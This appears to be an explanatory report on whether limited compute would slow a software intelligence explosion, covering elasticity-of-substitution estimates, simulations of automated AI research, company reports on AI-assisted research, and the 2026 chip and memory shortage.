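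| Above 1 | Effort eventually rises in proportion to labour | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ that high implausible, with good reason, since a constant team of human researchers would then be enough to set one off. For them, the question therefore depends on σ, which they estimate from company records.

To see how much depends on it, suppose compute and labour each start at 1 with equal weights, and compute stays at 1. The table shows research effort as labour multiplies.

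| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | None |

The second row uses σ = 5/6 exactly. At σ = 0.5, F = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). With K = 1, multiplying labour by a million makes the second term almost zero, so F is about 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The value 2.58 in the last row is one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

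The four rows differ by a factor of about 2.5 with ten times the labour, but by more than 100,000 with a million times. A company would therefore have trouble telling these cases apart through small experiments in which it adds some researchers.

The ceilings apply to effort in any one year, and they imply lower ceilings on the speed of improvement because the model raises effort to the power λ. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold ceiling on effort becomes an 8-fold ceiling on speed.

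### Whether the compute limit binds early

The sceptical case follows from the first row of the conditions. Once AI researchers have cut all the waste out of their experiments, adding more researchers will not help. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts this logic but doubts the limit would matter until late in the process.

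With equal weights, unlimited labour can speed up software progress by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 times at σ = 0.5, about 6 times at 0.71, 32 times at 0.83 and roughly 1,000 times at 0.91. Economists' estimates for other industries imply limits between about 2 and 100. For AI, Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to accept. He argues that a company with trillions of researchers far more capable than any person could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the failures early and rewrite every piece of code for efficiency. He therefore thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

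This is a judgement, though he formed it partly by talking to AI researchers. He admits that a sceptic could simply accept the low ceiling. His other arguments are about why studies of factories might mislead:

- Economists usually observe labour and capital in proportions that vary by a factor of about two. A software explosion would change the proportion by many thousands, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range.
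- The economic studies count workers and ignore how clever or fast they are. Davidson expects gains from cleverer and faster researchers to run into compute limits later than gains from more of them.
- Estimates over longer periods come out closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around the input they have more of. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days or weeks.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If a model of a given ability needs half the compute, a company can run twice as many experiments on it with the same chips, so the number of experiments isn't fixed even when compute is.

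The last of these is the most important, because it challenges the assumption that one input stays constant. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that fixed compute allows a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments, and that the objection fits poorly with the past decade. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is evidence against a strict bottleneck, but weaker evidence against a mild one, because rapid growth in research staff over the same years may have hidden the shortage.

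The ceiling, γ^(−σ/(1−σ)), is extremely sensitive to the compute weight γ when σ is near 1, yet Davidson calls this weight less important and sets it at one half throughout. At σ = 5/6, a weight of one half gives a ceiling of 32, two thirds gives less than 8, and one fifth gives more than 3,000. The weight corresponds to compute's share of research spending at the start, and AI companies spend heavily on experiments, so two thirds is not an extreme guess.

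Davidson's defence of an early explosion also depends on what "early" means. He points out that σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 give similar results until labour has grown a great deal. In the worked table, the results differ by about 15% when labour has grown tenfold and by a factor of three when it has grown a thousandfold. He estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, in which AI companies increase their effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

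### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) followed this with a simulation. It begins when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. Forethought assumes that software has supplied about half of recent AI progress, so achieving three years of total progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

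The simulation takes its starting speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with 8 in the middle. Its other main input is r, the number of times software doubles when accumulated research labour doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Forethought started from a measured value of about 1.4 for image-recognition software and raised it to 4 to include improvements in capability and in the fine-tuning that follows the main training. It then cut r to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware would be fixed, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen with time. The final range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both outcomes. Forethought also estimates that software is 6 to 16 years of recent progress away from its limit.

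| Total progress at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Most of the gain in these figures comes from the jump in pace on the first day, not from the feedback loop that the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. At Forethought's middle values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Fitting six years of software progress into one requires an average pace six times the recent one. Forethought assumes an initial jump of between 2 and 32 times, with each doubling in that range equally likely, which puts about 60% of the range above 6 and 17% above 20. The simulated results before rounding are 57% and 18%. The close match for ten years is partly luck, because the software limit stops some fast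 runs short of the threshold while acceleration carries some slower ones past it. Even so, the initial jump is the first assumption to question in the headline estimate.

The evidence for that jump is thin. Five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would speed up total progress by between 2 and 20 times, with an average of about 5, which Forethought converts to 10 times for software alone. Another group thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, from which a speedup of 21 times can be calculated. Forethought's simple economic model gives 15 times. Forethought chose a middle value below all three estimates, partly because weaker AIs would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

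Forethought's simulation assumes that σ equals 1, which Forethought flags as important. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, the simulation's middle values are φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. At σ = 1, progress accelerates if φ + λγ exceeds 1, and these values give 1.05. At any σ below 1, extra labour eventually stops contributing and the sum falls to 0.75. A lower σ could also rule out the initial jump. If compute and labour have equal weights, no amount of labour can raise research effort sixfold when σ is below about 0.72. If compute has a weight of two thirds, that cut-off rises to about 0.82. Forethought's 60% therefore holds only for someone who already thinks σ is fairly high, so it isn't independent evidence that compute won't limit progress.

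Assuming constant compute, on the other hand, makes the estimate too low, because a company in this position would probably keep receiving chips it had already ordered. Forethought notes that this would add to the progress from software.

### Loops strong enough to sustain themselves

The simulation describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's partial version of the loop is strong enough to speed itself up. They call progress self-sustaining if it accelerates without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. This is a weaker condition than an explosion to infinity, and it can hold temporarily.

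Their test multiplies three elasticities, each measuring the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. They are how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. If the product is above 1, an improvement in algorithms leads to a larger one.

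They estimate the return to research at 1, since algorithms and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Each 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the loop sustains itself if one extra point raises research productivity by about 15% (1% ÷ 0.065).

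Reports from Anthropic's engineers give a generous estimate of the actual figure. As of early 2025, studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model available in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, short of 15%. The true figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains and because labour is only part of what research needs, but they also think the figure is rising.

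On these numbers, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. An initial gain of 1 produces a further gain of 0.56, which produces another of 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. So if the elasticities stayed where they are, the loop would more than double the growth that outside inputs provide, but it could not sustain growth without them.

The conclusion is fragile, mostly because the return to research is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an alternative estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year once every stage of model-building is counted. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles the return and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the generous 9%. But they also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster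 than threefold a year, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

This does not contradict Forethought's 60%, because Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Forethought assumes that they do none of it. Both agree on where the loop might break. Cunningham and colleagues discuss shortages of human judgement, data, and compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. Any of these can weaken the loop even after it has passed 1.

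Chips could also limit AI progress through training, separately from experiments. Forethought assumes that doubling the quality of algorithms has the same effect on capability as doubling training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has instead been faster for very large models than for small ones. In their extreme illustration, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. An AI with a fixed stock of chips could then invent better algorithms that it couldn't use. Cunningham and colleagues also give a less gloomy explanation, which is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit huge models only because they kept getting more compute, and might find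 others with a fixed amount.

### Loops that pay for more chips

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a loop in which a more capable AI earns more money, which buys more compute, which makes the AI more capable. They do not estimate the strength of this loop because they expect it to be slower than the software loop. Leaving it out makes their 15% threshold too strict for a company that can buy chips freely.

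They combine loops that pass through several inputs using a method from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. The method starts with a list of every stock that builds up over time, such as algorithms, training compute and data. For each pair of stocks, it calculates how many per cent faster the first would build up if the second were 1% larger. These figures form a square table, or matrix, and growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the joint strength of all the loops, is above 1.

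Hoffman's model is about the smallest example. It has two stocks, software and hardware, and both build up at rates proportional to S^α · H^β. The dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the feedback loop, is α + β, so his growth results depended on that sum. If both exponents are 0.55, growth in either stock alone would fade, because its loop strength is only 0.55. Together they reach 1.1 and growth accelerates. If the supply of chips is frozen, the loop strength falls back to 0.55.

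The realistic case lies between buying chips freely and being unable to buy any. Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute builds up one-for-one with income and that a growing AI company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, which matches Hoffman's fixed price. If the price instead rises with the stock of chips, with elasticity η, growth accelerates only when α + β/(1 + η) is above 1. In the example, the sum drops below 1 once η passes 0.22, which means a 10% larger stock of chips raises the price by a little over 2%. So when the loops are only just strong enough for acceleration, a modest price response makes growth fade instead of accelerate. If the exponents were 0.8 each, η would have to reach 3 to have this effect.

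### Physical headroom

Compute also limits what a company can run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this limit in a model whose central quantity resembles Yudkowsky's k. This quantity is the research productivity that each gain in capability adds, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, gains amplify from one generation of AI to the next.

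In this model, spending more on research speeds up the whole process without moving the threshold. The speed of amplification also depends on how long an improvement takes to produce better research. If each gain comes back doubled after six months, a small lead can double at most once every six months, however much the company spends. If the loop instead runs through new chip factories, with the three-to-five-year delay that TSMC's chairman described, a lead can double at most about once every four years.

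Physical headroom is the compute that existing infrastructure can support divided by the compute that a capability requires, at the moment software would first reach that capability. Burtsev measures this headroom at an illustrative threshold for human-level AI. He assumes that a second threshold, for AI far beyond human level, needs 100 times as much compute, and that physical compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% annual growth. In his scenario, software would take 11.8 years to get from the first threshold to the second.

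| Headroom at the human-level threshold | Growth in compute needed for the second threshold | Years to build it at 28% a year | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5-fold | 10.1 | None |
| 2 | 50-fold | 15.6 | Second threshold about 4 years later |
| 0.75 | 133-fold | 19.6 | First threshold about 1 year later, second about 8 |

The number of years depends on Burtsev's growth rate and is not a forecast. He chose the hundredfold requirement and the 28% for illustration, and the growth rate looks far too low compared with recent growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take less than four years.

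Faster software progress makes headroom more important, though. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from human level to far beyond it in less than half a year. With a headroom of 8 and compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the company would need about two years to get enough chips to run that AI.

Burtsev treats this limit as separate from the feedback loop, so a lack of chips delays the use of a capability but doesn't change the threshold for amplification. He grants that compute could also strengthen the loop or shorten the development cycle, but sets that effect aside. The separation is hard to maintain once the AI is doing the research, because a company can't use an AI to help design its successor without the chips to run it. The shortage would then slow the loop itself, as it does in Whitfill and Wu's model when σ is below 1.

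## Measurements of whether more thinking can replace more chips

The growth models depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, and people had to take its value from studies of other industries. In 2025 Forethought quoted Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research. Economists have since tried to estimate it from company records, and computer scientists have run experiments that bear on it.

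### Staff and chips at four companies

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the mix of staff and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, companies buy more compute per employee, and the increase is larger the more easily they can swap one for the other.

The dataset has 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. Much of the data is guesswork.

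| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes operations and product staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's records of notable models, added up for each year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | Rests on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |
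| Wages | Financial statements from DeepMind and, for three years, OpenAI | Job postings and salary websites fill the gaps |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used | The mix of chips is a guess |

Their simpler model treats research compute as a single quantity and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster than the price fell. In the model, that rise is a response to price, so compute and labour look very easy to substitute for each other.

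Whitfill and Wu's other model adopts the sceptics' argument that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. It divides research compute by training compute to get the number of frontier-sized runs a company could do for research. Chips got cheaper, but the runs grew faster, so each experiment became more expensive. Statistically, this amounts to adding training compute as a second explanation, alongside price, for the rise in compute per employee. Training compute explains nearly all of the rise and leaves almost nothing for price. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

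Both results mostly survived changes to the sample and method.

| Version | σ, compute as one quantity | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of price | 2.77 | 0.13 |

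Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in every case, but the 0.89 estimate is below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements. Calculating the price of compute differently is enough to turn strong substitutes into weak complements. Whitfill and Wu also report wider standard errors that allow for the guesswork in the data. With those, the first estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.9, and the second could be as high as 0.7.

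They see advantages in each model. The simpler one has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute should not have changed its result. Both models could be wrong. In 2026 they co-authored Cunningham et al., which described the findings as inconclusive.

### What the one-third ratio does

The assumption that research compute always equals a third of training compute weakens the estimate more than its place in the table suggests. It makes research compute per employee equal to training compute divided by three times the headcount. The experiments model then adds training compute to the other side of the equation, where it cancels, leaving only headcount to explain. The −0.10 therefore reflects whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when staff were relatively expensive, and it contains no independent information about research compute.

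The assumption also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments each company could run, since that number is research compute divided by training compute. If σ were zero, a company with a constant number of experiments would have no reason to hire. But Cunningham and colleagues report that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, so either the ratio of research compute to training compute changed or σ is well above zero.

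A rough calculation puts σ between about 0.5 and 1. With a constant number of experiments, the model implies that headcount grows in proportion to the cost of an experiment relative to wages, raised to the power σ. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year across the industry, and computing power per dollar by about 1.3 times, so a frontier-sized experiment gets roughly 3.1 to 3.8 times as expensive each year. If wages stay level, headcount growth of two- to threefold a year gives this range for σ. These growth rates come from different samples, so the calculation only tests the model's internal consistency. The range covers nearly every position in the debate, from a twofold limit on what more research effort can achieve to almost no limit.

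Any constant ratio, whether one third or another value, drops out of the estimate, so only a change in the ratio would affect the result. There is evidence that the ratio did change. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. The ratio also varies between companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three developers, using stock-market filings for the two Chinese ones.

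| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

By this count OpenAI spent about nine dollars on experiments and other research for each dollar on final runs, compared with 33 cents under the one-third assumption. Some of the gap probably comes from definitions, because companies may count large preparatory runs as training. Denain and Wu also measure spending, which tends to overstate experiments' share of the computation done because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

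If research compute has grown faster than training compute, correcting for this would push the two estimates further apart. The simpler model's σ would rise, because compute per employee would have grown even more steeply than that model assumed. The other σ would fall, because the number of near-frontier experiments would have grown along with staff, making experiments and staff look more like complements. Davidson thinks companies can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than they used to, which implies that research compute has grown more slowly than training compute and that the estimates should be closer together.

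The simpler model also relies on rental prices for compute. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, as Davidson argues, the real price of research compute fell much faster than rental prices did. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold. Correcting for this lowers the estimated elasticity of substitution from 2.58 to about 1.3, so compute and labour are still substitutes, but only just.

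### Returns when compute stands still

Researchers can test the software loop with growth rates, without wage data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return to research of about 1, using years in which companies also kept adding chips. If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, only the labour input can grow. At a σ of 1, the loop's strength then equals the return to research multiplied by labour's share of the cost.

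They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.33. The loop accelerates only if its strength exceeds 1. Their highest estimate of algorithmic progress raises the strength to 0.7. Both figures count only the growing number of AI researchers that better software allows. Forethought gets above 1 largely by also counting improvements in how capable each researcher is. They therefore disagree about the value of smarter researchers as well as about chips. Historical data can't settle the value of smarter researchers, because companies have never had researchers far smarter than people.

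### Do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

The two models of σ differ on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models. Researchers can test this, at least on small AI models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. The estimate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), based on published results from hundreds of models.

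The first experiments were ablations, which remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same score. Most improvements since 2017 reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvements delivered a 7.9-fold gain over a pre-2017 design, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate measurements.

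The researchers then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. They estimated the advantage at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and, by extending the curves, 352-fold at those of 2023. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which give better advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, add another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements add a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms.

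*Algorithmic progress in language models* had fitted a statistical model that allowed algorithms to become more useful as compute grew, and found the effect negligible. But later published models are also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this question because they vary size directly. However, they have to extrapolate a long way, from tiny models to training runs of about 10²² operations. Their totals are also sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and years of tuning have favoured the Transformer. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have produced much of the recent progress.

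If the result holds, part of the threefold yearly gain in algorithms came from running existing ideas on larger machines. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing would lose that part. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a small, constant scale of compute, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, or roughly 30% a year. That estimate would be too pessimistic for a leading developer. Its compute would be constant but enormous, so it would immediately get the full benefit of a new design that works best at large scale. However, their accounting contains only two such changes in eleven years.

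They also argue that scarce compute makes good ideas harder to find, because an important idea may look modest in a small test. For example, the Kaplan scaling laws, published in 2020, were a worse guide than later ones, partly because they were based on models that were too small.

The Transformer is evidence on the other side, since its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) collects 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it.

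A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations because they only rearranged the same mathematics to run faster, although some of these needed a lot of hardware at once. About half of all the innovations would still have been possible if every team had been limited to eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Among the innovations that did use substantial compute, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s.

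OpenAI already has far more than that, since $5 billion a year rents 190,000 to 380,000 chips around the clock at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. This gap may overstate how much research compute companies buy beyond what innovation requires, because Barnett counts only published successes and leaves out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. Companies know what those cost, and they still choose to spend most of their research compute on something other than final runs. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues show that a few of them produce most of the gain. His estimates could also be too high, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

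### Experiments that vary labour or compute

Company records can't separate the effect of compute from everything else that changed over the same decade. A randomised trial could, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run one. Cunningham and colleagues describe how an AI company might randomly assign different amounts of staff and experimental compute to its teams and compare their progress. They concede that this is expensive and suggest cheaper versions. AI systems could do the research instead of human staff, or managers could estimate how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

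The survey would be cheap but would probably not reveal σ. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the number of researchers increases research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 47% if it is 2.58. No manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A trial that used AI systems as researchers could multiply labour many times, which is nearly impossible with people.

Several groups have now built parts of such an experiment. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that gives an AI research agent a fixed budget, which it draws on whenever it generates data or trains or evaluates a model. When the budget runs out, any training run in progress stops. An experimenter can vary only the budget and see how the agent's results change. *TasteVal* (2026) is suited to the opposite comparison, in which compute is fixed and judgement varies. It gives an AI researcher 40 hours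 on one H100 to reach the best score it can, while a separate coding agent carries out the experiments. Differences in the results show how much results on the same chip improve with better judgement.

Forty chip-hours is at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, a few times the total that Barnett estimates for the original Transformer paper. Tests of this size are therefore not trivial by historical standards, but an agent's success in one isn't evidence of how it would do in experiments that require thousands of chips.

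*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared runs of the same agent and model, 312 in total, and found that runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed their 40 experiments, using methods that needed less compute, so compute per experiment may matter even when the number of experiments is the same. But the agents chose how much compute to use, and the correlation may arise partly because agents keep going when their search is going well. Among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget, the correlation was only 0.12 and not clearly different from zero.

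*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of a team of AI agents. Under this formula, the best way to use twice as many chip-hours is to run about 1.4 times as many agents, each for about 1.4 times as long. This helps with allocating a budget, but it can't show whether thinking can replace compute, because each extra agent uses its own chip-hours, so labour and compute always grow together.

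Real AI companies also face this complication because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to think, so they compete with experiments for the same hardware. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding models grew 100-fold in six months, which shows the company moving chips from experiments to AI researchers. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and the growth alone isn't enough to tell how much compute the models use now.

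### What Anthropic reports about its own research

AI companies can observe their own research directly, but they choose what to publish and benefit when their models look capable. Anthropic has released the most, and its *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. According to gentic.news, a site that summarises AI news, Anthropic also compared the next step its models chose in a research session with the step a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Both measures concern the quality of AI labour and can't show how much faster research is going overall.

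According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That is well below the fourfold gain in productivity its engineers had reported in the spring.

The two figures are compatible, but they barely narrow the range of plausible values for σ. If labour becomes four times as productive while compute stays the same, research effort rises 1.6-fold at a σ of 0.5, twofold at 1 and 2.3-fold at 2.58, again with equal weights. A gain somewhat below twofold fits a σ of 0.5 and nearly fits 1. It would also fit 2.58 if the engineers had overestimated their productivity, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

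The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic attributes the remaining delay to human code review, which has become the constraint because the models write code faster than people can check it. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If two thirds of the work goes four times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes only twice as fast.

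The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers it unlikely that chip or energy shortages will stall progress, since it has seen no sign of the trend flattening. But developers kept adding chips during the years that trend covers, so it can't show what would happen if they stopped. Anthropic's position also seems to change when AI improves itself without human involvement. According to gentic.news, compute determines the pace of progress in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement.

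## The chip shortage of 2026 and the pace of AI progress

In 2026 AI developers wanted much more hardware than suppliers could deliver. Makers of wafers, memory, lasers and circuit boards all had more orders than they could fill, and some expected the shortage to last until 2030. The year is an early test of how scarce hardware affects AI progress, although other things also changed that year.

### Wafers

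TSMC first used its 3-nanometre process, N3, mainly to make chips for phones and PCs. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, explain in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD then moved their main AI processors to N3 at about the same time. The researchers expected in March that TSMC would run its N3 lines at more than 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026 but still fall short of demand for two years.

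TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April that he was bringing in all the equipment he could but "our supply is very tight" (transcript of *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). At the annual shareholders' meeting, he said that supply would trail demand for "several years" and that the new plants in Arizona would not close the gap (Financial Express, *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*).

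TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process that has reached its planned size, but it made an exception for N3. The table compares the start dates TSMC gave in April with those it gave on its October call. The October dates come from 张's (2026) Chinese transcript of that call, in *台积电法说会*.

| 3-nanometre fab | Volume production, as planned in April 2026 | As planned in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
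| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 | 2028 |
| Another new fab in Tainan | Not yet announced | First half of 2028 |

TSMC spent much more over the same period. SemiWiki puts its capital spending at $40–41 billion in 2025. The company planned $52–56 billion for 2026, then raised the plan to $60–64 billion in July, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By October it had added one more fab to its plans, due in 2028, and brought the Arizona date forward by a few months at most.

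The Arizona fab shows why spending more does so little to speed up new production. Builders had finished it by April 2026, yet TSMC needed more than another year to install the equipment and start volume production. Elsewhere, TSMC lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free area where the equipment stands, so it must put up buildings first. In July TSMC's finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October he described the supply of equipment as tight.

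The second new fab in Tainan will start production at most 20 months after TSMC announced it, much faster than the three to five years Wei quoted for Elon Musk's TeraFab. TSMC already has the process, staff and suppliers for another N3 fab, and perhaps part of the building, so Wei's figure applies better to a newcomer. Even TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new generation such as A14, its next major process, and bring it to volume production. By October TSMC was in talks with Musk's company about using TeraFab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such plant.

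Some of the delay was TSMC's choice. The AI boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. Since new capacity takes years to build, decisions made in 2023 and 2024 largely fixed what TSMC could sell in 2026. Wei had reason to be cautious, because a fab loses a lot of money if demand has gone by the time it opens. When an analyst asked him whether AI demand was real, he said he was "very nervous" about the $52–56 billion TSMC was about to spend, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*.

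Meanwhile, TSMC tried to get more wafers from its existing plants. It converted 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production, shared work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, and planned to close two old fabs that process smaller wafers and use the space to support its newest fabs.

### Memory

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, and it competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers. The newest HBM stacks also need a bottom layer that TSMC makes on its N3 process.

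SK Hynix's forecasts extend further than any other supplier's. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the tightest year in the history of the memory industry and that demand would exceed the company's capacity beyond 2030 (杨, *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺*). In October the company repeated that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

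Memory makers benefit when customers expect a shortage, because those customers then sign long contracts. But Micron's chief executive said he couldn't tell when supply would catch up. The forecasts are better evidence about supply, which the companies control, than about demand. SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI companies would cut their spending. If they did, the shortage could end years earlier than forecast, even if no new fabs were built.

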